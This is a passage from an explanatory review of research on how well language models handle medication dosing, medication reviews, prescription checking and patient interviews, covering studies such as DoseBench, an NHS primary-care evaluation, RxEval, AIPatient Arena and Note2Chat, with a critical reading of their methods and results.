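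An ordinary computer program could easily check the three limits if it had the doses and times, but extracting these from people's questions is harder. The researchers wrote a program that searched each question for the drug, the dose and the times, then applied fixed rules from the labels. It failed to interpret 189 of the 230 questions, in 162 cases because it could not extract the timing. People write "since last night" or "a couple of hours ago", and the program could not convert most such phrases into hours. Language models are much better at reading them, so one obvious design is to have the model extract the doses and times and a program check them against the limits. That would deal with faulty arithmetic and skipped limits, though someone would still have to ask about doses the person had not mentioned.

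### How far the results reach

DoseBench covers two drugs in adults, with rules simple enough to print on a box. Six of the eight models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and five of those are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The two newer models ran without extended reasoning. The results are therefore poor evidence about the best chatbots of late 2026, but they apply to small models that are cheap to run, which developers may well choose for a health app.

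The labels are also strict. Annotators never assumed that a person who mentioned no earlier doses had taken none, and their policy was to label most questions about side effects "ambiguous". A pharmacist faced with an incomplete question might sensibly reply, "Yes, as long as you've had no more than four today." The three-way choice doesn't allow that answer, so a model that favoured it would have to pick "yes" or "ambiguous" and might be marked wrong. The test also didn't let models ask a question back, as a chatbot in ordinary use can.

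The false-approval rate measures how often a model would let someone break the label's rules, which does not always lead to injury. According to the NHS, one extra dose of paracetamol is unlikely to cause problems, although taking too much can damage the liver. The harm depends on the size of the excess, how often it happens and the person, since people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose.

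### Calculating a dose when every fact is given

Models do much better when the question contains everything they need. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine calculations to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards and to three models. Doses for children usually depend on weight, so errors are easy to make. In one question, a doctor orders 10 mg of the painkiller dipyrone per kilogram for a 10 kg child, and the bottle contains 1.25 g in every 5 ml. The child needs 100 mg and each millilitre contains 250 mg, so the answer is 0.4 ml.

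ChatGPT-4o and Claude got all nine right. The nurses averaged 93%, and 83% of them correctly answered the question they found hardest. Llama 3 8B, the small model that only matched the always-no program on DoseBench, got three of the nine wrong, each time with a dose that was too low. Nine questions are very few, but the result makes it unlikely that the better models' errors on DoseBench come from arithmetic. The nurses' questions stated the patient's weight, the order and the strength of the medicine, and each had one answer, so they didn't require noticing that a fact was missing or deciding which of three limits applied.

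Models got doses wrong more often when they had to write a whole treatment plan. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark*, gave ten models the records of 70 outpatients from two Chinese hospitals, and experienced general practitioners graded the plans. For one patient, Qwen2.5-72B recommended 10,000 units of ulinastatin, a drug used for an inflamed pancreas, when the guideline dose was 100,000. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model had learned the wrong figure or dropped a zero while writing.

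Dosage guidance was missing or wrong in two of the 70 cases for DeepSeek-R1, which had the fewest such faults, and in 17 for GPT-4-turbo, which had the most. The second-best model, o1-preview, had four. Like DeepSeek-R1, it writes out its reasoning at length before answering, which fits the suspicion that DoseBench's settings handicapped the newer GPT models. But HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a much smaller medical model that also reasons at length, had ten. All ten models are now old, and the count combines wrong doses with missing ones, so we can't tell from it how many patients would have taken the wrong amount.

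All ten models left out an important drug more often than they gave poor dosage guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 24 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in five. The models had generally outscored doctors who took the same multiple-choice test, but on these cases only DeepSeek-R1 matched even the doctors with less than five years' experience. Some errors occurred even though the relevant fact was in the record. In one case of chronic kidney disease, three models chose or adjusted diabetes drugs without accounting for the patient's kidney function.

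## Reviewing the medicines of 277 NHS patients

People who take several medicines for years need periodic reviews of the whole list, because drugs can interact harmfully, doses can become unsuitable and prescriptions can continue after they are no longer needed. The NHS, Britain's public health service, does not have enough staff to carry out all the reviews it plans. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could do these reviews from patients' real records.

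The records covered 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. The researchers chose 300 patients from a subset of 200,000. A hundred had met at least one standard warning sign, such as taking a beta-blocker despite having asthma. Another hundred had met none but were similar to the first group in age, sex, number of prescriptions and contact with their GP. The last hundred had also met none, and were chosen so that the model had flagged a problem in half of them. The researchers then excluded 23 patients because of poor data, which left 277. These patients' cases were much more complex than those of typical GP patients.

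The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It received each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays in date order, but not doctors' free-text notes. It could not consult a formulary or guideline, or ask questions. The researchers told it to list the problems, give evidence for each and propose a specific action.

The patients' records couldn't be used to determine the right answers, because the codes from medication reviews barely predicted whether medicines would change. Within three months of a review, about 31% of medicines had changed if the codes indicated a problem, and about 30% if they indicated none. So an experienced clinician who specialises in medication safety reviewed each patient, marked each of the model's findings right or wrong, noted anything it had missed and graded the action it proposed.

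### From spotting a problem to fixing it

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients and none in the other 71. The model flagged all 206, along with 12 of the 71 who needed no action. It was therefore right about whether action was needed for 96% of patients.

It did much worse at working out what was wrong. It identified every problem correctly in 121 of the 206 patients and only some of them in the other 85. In 28 of those, everything it reported was correct, but it left something out. For the 121 patients whose problems it fully identified, it proposed the right action in 71, a partly right one in 46 and a wrong one in four.

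The model's reviews were fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (47%), including 59 who needed no action. Among the 206 patients who needed action, 71 reviews (34%) were fully correct.

This is a strict standard, since one mistake in a long list of problems means the whole review fails. The model did better on the standard warning signs. Of 52 cases where the clinician agreed that the warning sign mattered, it identified the problem in 43 and proposed the right action in 40. It also did better on patients taking fewer medicines. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partly correct reviews, it averaged 0.83 for people on four or fewer and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Adding a line to the record that described the patient as White, Asian or Black made no measurable difference.

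### Five kinds of failure

Normand's team counted 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Number | One patient | The model's advice | The clinician's objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting confidently on uncertain information | 51 | A woman of 32 on the contraceptive pill, with a pregnancy on record from five months earlier | Stop the pill immediately | She may no longer be pregnant, so check first |
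| Following a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | A frail woman of 80 with heart failure and kidney disease, who had come off four heart medicines nine months earlier | Restart all four | Stopping them was appropriate planning for the end of her life |
| Misunderstanding how British healthcare works | 30 | A woman of 56 taking the blood-pressure drug ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet | Stop the 1.25 mg tablet as a duplicate | Her intended dose is 3.75 mg, which no single tablet contains |
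| Getting facts wrong | 25 | A patient on Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate | Treat the brand as a source of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents clots | It contains no clopidogrel |
| Taking unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | A woman of 27 with severe obesity on the contraceptive pill | Stop the pill, then discuss alternatives | She would have no contraception in the meantime |

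The model made two other mistakes about Monomil XL. It classed the brand as a calcium-channel blocker, a different type of heart drug, for one patient and as an opioid for another. It evidently didn't know what the brand was and guessed each time, rather than repeating one wrong fact it had learned. Looking the name up in a drug database would prevent these mistakes.

A clinician also rated the probable harm from each failure if someone followed the advice without checking it. The ratings were no harm for 48.3% of failures, mild harm for 43.5% and moderate harm, meaning extra treatment or lasting damage, for 7.5%. One failure could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause a death. The researchers point out that changing a long-term medicine may carry less risk of serious harm than treating an emergency.

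The potentially severe case involved a 76-year-old woman with heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. She was taking verapamil, which is unsafe in heart failure, and the model recommended stopping it at once. But she was taking it to control her heart rate, so a doctor would need to consider a safer replacement and speak to a specialist. The researchers' instructions may have encouraged this mistake. Their example of a good answer, for a patient with a different problem, began "Stop verapamil immediately". They also told the model that a referral to a specialist did not count as an action unless it also specified what should happen.

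### How many failures were about facts?

Normand and colleagues classify only the 25 factual errors, 14% of the total, as failures of knowledge. They call the other 153 (86%) contextual, and conclude that giving models more medical text to consult will not fix most of the errors. This conclusion matters for every attempt to improve models with guidelines and formularies, so the 14% figure is worth checking.

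The 30 failures about British healthcare are harder to classify. The researchers attribute them to "a gap in base knowledge", because few written sources explain such customs. If all 30 count as missing knowledge, the factual share rises from 14% to 31%. But the model's instructions already included the general rule that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose, and the model did not apply it to the ramipril record. It may have lacked the narrower fact that nobody makes a 3.75 mg tablet. For another woman, who took 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of perindopril, it recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist. The researchers classified that failure under British practice too, though it looks like a factual error.

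Some other errors could also be classed as either factual or contextual. The model twice advised starting ramipril because of high blood-pressure readings from a clinic, although British guidance relies on readings taken at home or over a full day. One of these is classed as a factual error and the other as a contextual one. In another case, the model advised lowering a man's dose of the anticoagulant apixaban because of his kidney result, although the guideline requires a second reason, such as old age or low weight. The model may have lacked this information or failed to apply it. Advising a patient to stop ibuprofen and start a drug that protects the stomach from ibuprofen is an error of logic, but it is misclassed as factual.

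The researchers never asked the model about these facts separately, which would have settled many of the doubtful cases. Their results still support a weaker claim, that factual errors were probably more common than 14% but still a minority.

"Contextual" also covers two faults with different remedies. Missing patient information played a part in 54 failures (30% of the total), where the model should have gathered more information before acting. Of these, 42 were overconfident failures and 12 involved unsafe steps. One example is the case of the contraceptive pill and the five-month-old pregnancy, which a single question to the patient would have resolved.

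Leaving out the doctors' notes must have made this worse. A full set of notes might explain why someone had started verapamil or what a frail patient wanted from treatment. But a few prescriptions carried a short comment, and the model did not always use it. A man of 95 appeared to be on two similar blood-pressure drugs, ramipril and quinapril, and the model warned of a dangerous duplication, although a comment in the record explained that he was taking ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock. For a woman of 39 with type 1 diabetes, the GP record listed no insulin, and the model recommended starting it urgently. Nobody with that disease lives long without insulin, so she was almost certainly getting it from a hospital. The model could have inferred from general medical knowledge that the record was incomplete.

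### One reviewer, who could see the model's answers

All these figures depend on one clinician's judgement. The clinician first read each record to decide whether it held enough information, but graded the case with the model's answer in view. Seeing an answer makes it easier for a reviewer to agree with it and may distract them from problems it leaves out.

The researchers ran the model ten times on each record to estimate this effect. A fresh run would have matched the clinician's yes-or-no verdicts for about 88% of patients, compared with 96% for the run the clinician had seen. They treat the gap of eight percentage points as the minimum amount by which seeing the answers raised the clinician's agreement with the model. The model's perfect score for detecting patients with a problem also looks less secure, because a typical rerun would have missed about seven of the 206.

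Another reason to suspect that the clinician agreed too readily is that the verdicts on the last hundred patients, when scaled up, imply that about 42% of adults without any of the standard warning signs have a medication problem that needs action. That is a very high figure, though it may be correct.

A second reviewer might also have accepted some of the advice that this clinician rejected, because specialists in medication safety differ. The clinician disagreed with the standard warning signs in 22 of 73 cases. So the 47% could be too high or too low, though the influence of the visible answers makes an overestimate more likely.

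The model's answers varied widely between runs on the same record. On an automated version of the score, the best and worst of ten runs typically differed by more than half of the full scale. The counts of each kind of failure come from a single run, so another run would have given somewhat different counts.

The researchers used the same automatic score to compare gpt-oss-120b with smaller models that they could run inside the secure system. It averaged 0.46 with medium reasoning effort and 0.44 with high effort, a difference within the margin of error, so longer reasoning didn't help here, although it may well have helped with the painkiller questions in DoseBench. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.33, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 0.20, and MedGemma, a version of Gemma with further medical training, scored 0.24. Under the scoring rules, a program that never found a problem would score about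 0.26 on these 277 patients. The comparison favours gpt-oss-120b, because the list of correct findings came from the clinician's review of its answers. It also leaves out the large commercial models, which are stronger.

### Textbook prescriptions and the pharmacists

Commercial models have done well against pharmacists on a related task, checking a written prescription for mistakes. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) present RxBench, a set of more than 2,200 questions from textbooks used to train clinical pharmacists in China. They gave 100 of the questions to the models and to 27 hospital pharmacists, who had two hours and no reference books.

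On the 51 questions with one right answer, the pharmacists averaged between 83% and 90%, depending on their rank. Grok 4 scored 94%, two questions more than the most senior pharmacists, and Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92%. The gap was much wider on ten questions that could have several right answers. Qwen3-235B got eight fully right, while each rank of pharmacist averaged little more than two.

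The remaining 39 questions came closest to real work. Each described a patient and a prescription, and asked what was wrong and what to do about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.43 out of 1. The most senior pharmacists averaged 0.32, the most junior 0.25, and GPT-4o scored 0.23. Scores were low partly because an answer that put the mistake in the wrong category got zero, so a pharmacist could spot an excessive dose and still lose every mark.

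The best models beat these pharmacists on these questions. But the pharmacists could not look things up during the exam, as they can at work, while the models could still draw on what they had absorbed in training, which may include the textbooks. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that textbook cases may not capture the variety of real practice.

Chatbots did less well in a newer test. Huang, Sun and Liu (2026), in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, tested five chatbots with internet access on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese national competition for pharmacists. The official answers listed 270 problems. Kimi K2 found 70% of them, DeepSeek 65%, Qwen3.5-Plus 57%, Doubao 52% and GPT-4o-mini, the small 2024 model that approved so many forbidden painkiller doses, 45%. No pharmacists took the test, so we can't tell whether the chatbots did better or worse than people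 would.

The chatbots were best at noticing that a drug was in the wrong form or given by the wrong route, finding 78% of these problems on average. They found only 41% of the cases in which the drug didn't suit the diagnosis. A wrong route is often visible in the prescription itself, but spotting a mismatch with the diagnosis requires considering the drug and the illness together. The best chatbot missed three problems in ten, even though Huang and colleagues left false alarms out of the score, so a chatbot would not have lost marks for flagging everything.

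### Real hospital records with a list of options

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a useful step between textbook cases and real records, which differ in many ways. Its 1,547 questions come from the records of 584 patients at an American hospital. Each question gives the patient's history and everything recorded during the stay until a doctor prescribed something new. The model must pick what the doctor ordered, including the dose and route, from about seven options, of which two are correct on average.

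The researchers used GPT-5 models to write the wrong options by altering a step in the reasoning behind a correct one. For example, if a patient has pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, reasoning that ignores the allergy could produce amoxicillin with clavulanate as a wrong option. To rule it out, a model being tested has to consider the allergy as well as know how to treat pneumonia. A physician checked 95 of these wrong options and judged 97% of them clearly inappropriate for the patient.

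GPT-5 picked exactly the right set of options in 48.7% of questions, the most of the 16 models. (The paper's abstract gives the best result as 46.1%, the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led on a measure that gives partial credit.) GPT-4o picked the right set in 21.7% of questions, despite scoring above 89% on medical licensing questions. GPT-5 was right 69% of the time when only one option was correct, but 6% of the time when seven or more were.

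Unlike the NHS researchers, Chen and colleagues tested directly whether a mistake came from missing knowledge. In 137 cases, two of Google's faster models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, had chosen a drug to which the patient was allergic. The researchers asked those questions again with the allergy list repeated at the end, and in 117 cases (85%) the model no longer chose any such drug. The repeated list added no new information, so in those cases the model must already have contained the knowledge it needed and not used it. Repeating the list is also a hint that allergies matter, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model hadn't processed the list the first time.

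GPT-5.4 made the same kind of mistake when it chose enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. It also chose intravenous magnesium, which the kidneys clear, for a patient whose blood test pointed to poor kidney function. The record did not state that kidney function was poor, so the model would have had to infer it from the test result.

### Why the scores differ so much

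Part of the gap between the high and low scores comes from what the researchers counted. The NHS model correctly judged whether there was a problem for 96% of patients, but got the whole review right for 47%. Recognising a good answer is also easier than writing one, even for a textbook case. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86% of the one-answer questions right in the full RxBench set, but scored 0.43 in the pharmacists' exam when it had to describe the problem and propose a remedy.

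Gemma 3 27B is the only model tested on RxBench, RxEval and the NHS records. It answered 59% of RxBench's one-answer questions correctly and chose exactly the right drugs in 10% of RxEval's questions. Its score of 0.20 on the NHS records was lower than a program that never found a problem would get. The scales differ, and Gemma is weak by current standards, but its results show that the choice of models doesn't fully explain the contrast between the studies.

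Real records are also long. The average adult in the Cheshire and Merseyside data had about 1,000 entries, some decades old, while a textbook case is usually a paragraph in which every detail matters. Length may be less of an obstacle for newer models. In RxEval, Gemini 3 Flash did noticeably worse on questions from late in a hospital stay, when the record was longer, than on early ones, but GPT-5 did about equally well on both.

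A stronger model can't make up for missing facts. Exam questions and textbook cases supply the necessary facts, and the RxEval team kept only prescriptions that the record could explain. The NHS records didn't always contain what the model needed. For example, the data didn't include whether the 32-year-old woman was still pregnant, and the model had no way to ask her.

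## Interviewing simulated patients: what the models fail to ask

To test how well a chatbot asks patients for missing facts, researchers withhold most of the case. The model starts with a few facts, such as the patient's age and main complaint. It then questions a simulated patient, either a person or another program answering from the hidden case, and decides when it has enough information to give a diagnosis or a treatment. Researchers score whether the questions brought out the important facts and whether the conclusion was right.

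Models do worse when they have to question a simulated patient than when they read a complete written case. In *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), a model received part of a case and could ask for more information before answering. GPT-4 and Llama-3 struggled to gather what they needed, and simply telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses less accurate. Models also lost accuracy in CRAFT-MD, a test published in 2025, when they had to get the facts from a simulated conversation instead of reading them in a vignette.

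### Fifteen questions for a hospital patient

Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AIPatient Arena*, graded the interview as well as the diagnosis. They built simulated patients from the records of 437 adults who had been in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. A program turned each patient's symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and allergies into a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items. The simulated patient answered from this graph. Twelve models played a doctor in an outpatient clinic. They could ask up to 15 questions, one at a time, and then had to write a summary, a diagnosis and a list of drugs with reasons.

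GPT-5 graded every consultation in eight areas. Each area started at five points, and GPT-5 deducted points for failures on a list that doctors had helped to write. For example, it deducted one point for leaving out a critical topic and half a point for failing to follow up a "don't know" within three turns.

The models were good at holding a conversation. They scored between 4.4 and 5.0 for how they asked questions, but only between 2.1 and 3.0 for how much of the necessary information they covered. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score, got 4.99 for questioning and 2.48 for coverage. The table shows how often the most common failures occurred.

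| Failure | Lowest rate | Highest rate | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did not ask about past illnesses | 62% (HuatuoGPT-o1) | 95% (DeepSeek-V3) | 93% |
| Did not follow up an uncertain answer | 90% (Qwen3-235B) | 99% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) | 90% |
| Repeated a question | 1% (GPT-5.5) | 52% (HuatuoGPT-o1) | 1% |
| Ignored the patient's worries or feelings | 5% (two Claude models) | 46% (HuatuoGPT-o1) | 34% |

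The models also often failed to ask about allergies. Newer models were not reliably more thorough. GPT-5.5 almost never repeated itself, but it failed to ask about past illnesses more often than the much older GPT-4o, which left them out in 66% of consultations.

Some of these rates probably make the models look worse than they are. Fifteen questions are not many for someone ill enough to need intensive care, and no doctors took the same test, so we don't know how much they would have left out. When the record has nothing on a subject, the simulated patient can only answer that it is unsure, and it may then be sensible for the model to move on.

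The grading is also open to doubt, because GPT-5 graded the consultations of the two top-ranked models, itself and GPT-5.5. Twenty clinicians reviewed the grading of 120 consultations and largely agreed with it. But like the clinician in the NHS study, they could see GPT-5's verdicts as they judged, and none of the 120 consultations came from GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

### From an unasked question to a wrong drug

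Suppose a woman in Copenhagen tells a chatbot that it burns when she urinates. The chatbot asks about duration, fever, back pain and pregnancy, and she says the burning started two days ago and answers no to the rest. It concludes that she has cystitis and recommends the standard Copenhagen course of pivmecillinam. But penicillin once made her throat swell. She didn't mention this because the chatbot didn't ask about drug allergies, and she has no reason to know that pivmecillinam is a penicillin. The chatbot's questions were sensible and the dose was correct, but that one further question would have changed the drug to nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim.

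In RxEval, repeating the patient's allergy list usually stopped models from choosing a drug that was on it. That can't help this woman, because the chatbot doesn't have her allergy list.

One consultation that Niu and colleagues describe came close to this. The patient was a 71-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. The model used its fifteenth question to go back over his heart failure, although it already had that information, and never asked about allergies. GPT-5 found none of the recommended drugs unsafe, so the omission did no harm this time. But the model also lost points for leaving out ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that can be dangerous to people with a severe allergy to it or to some related drugs. If it had recommended ceftriaxone, it would have done so without asking whether he had such an allergy.

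Some wrong diagnoses came after the model had gathered enough patient information. Niu and colleagues also had GPT-5 judge whether each conversation contained enough evidence for a correct diagnosis. By that measure, GPT-4o gathered enough in 319 of 442 consultations (72%), but its diagnosis was right in only 46% of the 442. So in at least a quarter of its consultations, GPT-4o had enough evidence and still got the diagnosis wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest diagnostic accuracy, gathered enough evidence in 72% of its consultations and was right in 62%.

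The researchers then looked at 190 cases in which every model had gathered enough evidence for a diagnosis. Diagnosis scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher than across all cases, while medication scores hardly changed. Niu and colleagues suggest that safe prescribing depends on other abilities, such as recognising when a drug is unsuitable. That may be true, but a model can establish that someone has pneumonia without asking about allergies or kidney function, so we can't tell from this comparison whether more thorough interviews would lead to better prescriptions.

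### Stopping too early

In medicine, premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with two interviews of the same patient, who has had a headache for three weeks. One examiner assumes a tension headache, asks only questions that fit it (about stress, screen time, fluids and family history), and makes that diagnosis. The other asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain and changes in vision, and finds giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated.

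*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on ten fictional cases of stroke and related conditions. A neurosurgeon played every patient, in Japanese, and scored the models. The models could ask up to 20 questions and were told to always ask about past illnesses, medicines and allergies. They then wrote up the history and proposed tests and treatments one at a time. History and treatment each counted for half of a case's score, and an error that could directly threaten the patient's life reduced that half to zero.

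The right number of questions depends on how urgent the case is. One patient had just had a stroke and needed a clot-dissolving drug quickly, so it was best to ask only the essential questions. In the eight less urgent cases, models that asked more questions tended to take better histories, with a correlation of 0.65 across 16 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked few questions, and Masuda and colleagues suspect that it often stopped too early. But Qwen3-Max used all 20 questions and earned only 61% of the points for history-taking in these cases, and Kimi K2.6 averaged 16.5 questions and earned 52.5%.

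The nine newer models tested in June 2026 averaged 69.5% overall, compared with 48.7% for the nine tested in October 2025, and life-threatening errors fell from 14 to three. Before testing, the researchers had decided that a model needed to score at least 80% and make no life-threatening errors to safely support stroke care. Claude Fable 5 (87.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (80.3%) met both criteria.

Two of the three remaining life-threatening errors were dosing errors that no question to the patient would have prevented. The models recommended the Western dose of the clot-dissolving drug instead of the Japanese one, even though the whole conversation was in Japanese. Two of the older models had made the same mistake, which resembles the failure on Norwegian antibiotic doses.

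The scores are less certain than their decimal places suggest, because each model went through the ten cases only once and the neurosurgeon knew which model was answering. Opus 4.7 passed so narrowly that it might well fail on a second attempt. No doctors took the test, so we can't tell from it how the best models compare with them.

### Decide, ask or hand over

A model that lacks information has two safe options, asking for more or passing the patient to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) had models choose between these and making a diagnosis. They showed the models 50 artificial cases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its facts, for 200 situations in all. They did not tell the models how much was missing. A model that chose to ask picked one question from a list, received the answer and then had to diagnose or pass the patient to a clinician.

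| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Handed over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |

In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the models chose differently. Nobody had established which choice was best in each situation, so the table can't show whether Gemini was overconfident or Qwen too hesitant. But Qwen still asked for more information in half the cases where it already had every fact, which suggests it was poor at recognising when it had enough. GPT-5.6 Terra ran without extended reasoning, as it did in DoseBench, and might have chosen differently with it.

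Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen asked useful questions. In 105 situations, they compared how it did after getting the answer to its own question with how it did after getting the answer to one picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own question and 57% after the random one. It made a correct diagnosis in 44% of all 105 situations after its own question and 38% after the random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When it made a diagnosis, it was right about two thirds of the time either way. Its own questions may have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, but there is little sign that they made its diagnoses more accurate.

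Being able to ask for more information didn't make Qwen more accurate overall. When it could only diagnose or abstain, it diagnosed correctly in 52.5% of situations and wrongly in 16.0%. When it could also ask, the figures were 39.0% and 15.0%. The rules explain part of the drop in correct diagnoses, because Qwen could ask only once, and asking when no information was left counted as no diagnosis.

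### A system that out-diagnosed physicians

The best evidence that AI can gather information well comes from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and debate the results before settling on an answer. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both could see a finding only if they asked for it or ordered the right test.

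Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. Physicians without references diagnosed 22% correctly, according to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

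These differences are large, and the system had to work out for itself which facts to look for. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the system's strength came from the underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best. The panel arrangement improved its performance further.

The same model, GPT-5.5, failed to ask about past illnesses in 93% of the consultations in AIPatient Arena. The two results are compatible because MAI-DxO could order tests, and a scan or biopsy can reveal a disease that the interview missed. In AIPatient Arena, the models had only the patient's answers. In addition, Microsoft's headline scores count correct diagnoses, and a system can identify a rare disease without learning which drugs the patient can take, since hospital tests seldom reveal a drug allergy that nobody has asked about.

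The study doesn't show how the system would perform with real patients. A program supplied the findings clearly and on request, whereas real people leave facts out, forget dates and misunderstand questions. The physicians were generalists, although hospitals would normally refer the hardest cases to specialists. That objection is weaker for the emergency cases, where the system's lead was smaller but still substantial. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study also did not establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, and Google's AMIE system has already interviewed some.

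### Training a model to take a history

Models may ask poor questions partly because they have had few good interviews to learn from. Recordings of consultations are scarce and private. Hospitals have far more medical notes, in which a doctor has written down the findings that mattered. Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Note2Chat*, worked backwards from such notes to the conversations that could have produced them. They used the notes of 4,972 American hospital patients with one of ten conditions, such as heart failure, pneumonia and asthma, whose symptoms often overlap. They kept 500 patients for testing and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rest in five steps:

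1. A language model extracts the findings that a doctor could have learned by asking, and leaves out laboratory results and treatment.
2. It writes a conversation in which a doctor asks about these findings, guided by a decision tree that links them to possible diagnoses. A further check adds missing questions and corrects places where the doctor refers to a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned yet.
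3. The researchers train the small model on these conversations.
4. The trained model interviews simulated patients many times. The researchers keep the interviews that reached the right diagnosis and brought out the most findings, and train the model on those too. This prepares it for questions that lead nowhere, which are rare in the written conversations.
5. The researchers score further interviews, pair good ones with bad ones for the same patient, and train the model to prefer the good ones. An interview scores higher for bringing out more findings and for ranking the right diagnosis near the top, and lower for being long. A lucky guess after few findings earns little.

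A second version of the method scores each turn separately, which also teaches the model when to stop asking questions. A question scores 1 if it brings out a new finding and 0 if it doesn't. A diagnosis scores at most the share of findings gathered so far, depending on how high the correct answer ranks. With 60% of the findings gathered, a diagnosis can score no more than 0.6, so another question is the better choice if it is likely to bring out a new finding. Once questions stop producing new findings, a diagnosis scores higher. In this version, the model also writes a summary of the case so far and a plan for what to do next before each turn, both hidden from the patient.

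| Model | Findings brought out | Right diagnosis ranked first | Average turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 15.7% | 38.8% | 10.3 |
| GPT-4o | 33.2% | 49.0% | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.5% | 51.4% | 31.9 |
| Note2Chat, whole interviews scored | 55.4% | 62.0% | 27.5 |
| Note2Chat, each turn scored | 46.2% | 70.0% | 17.3 |

The version that scored each turn beat GPT-4o by 21 percentage points on diagnosis and used fewer turns. The model's accuracy rose during training from 38.8% to 54.8% with the written conversations, to 60.8% with its own interviews and to 70.0% with the scored pairs. On 20 of the cases, the trained model did about as well as a practising clinician.

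This is a large gain for a small model, but the researchers trained and tested it on the same ten conditions and compared it with models that are now old. It may do less well on other illnesses or with another hospital's notes. The simulated patients were programs, and the researchers did not test whether better interviews led to better treatment.

The training may not do much to make the model ask about allergies either, because it rewards findings from the note's account of the present illness, and hospital notes usually list allergies elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues print a sample interview between the version trained on whole interviews and a patient with chest pain, fever and a sore throat. When the model asks about past illnesses, the patient reports a liver transplant. The patient answers "I'm not sure" to the next two questions, and the model moves on both times. After eight questions,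 it correctly ranks pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis, but it has not asked about antibiotic allergies, even though pneumonia often requires an antibiotic.

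## Members of the public asking a chatbot: the Oxford trial

The simulated patients in these interview tests answered the model's questions but never had to act on its advice. Someone who falls ill at home has to decide what to type, make sense of the reply and choose what to do next. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether a chatbot helps people make that choice, in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

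Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario and chose the service they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario, and naming any one of them counted as correct.

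The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group used a chatbot running GPT-4o, another used Llama 3, and a third used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most of them used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

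| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model chose the right care, given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
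| Participant chose the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If about a third of chatbot users named one, a little under half of the control group did. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the right answer got lost

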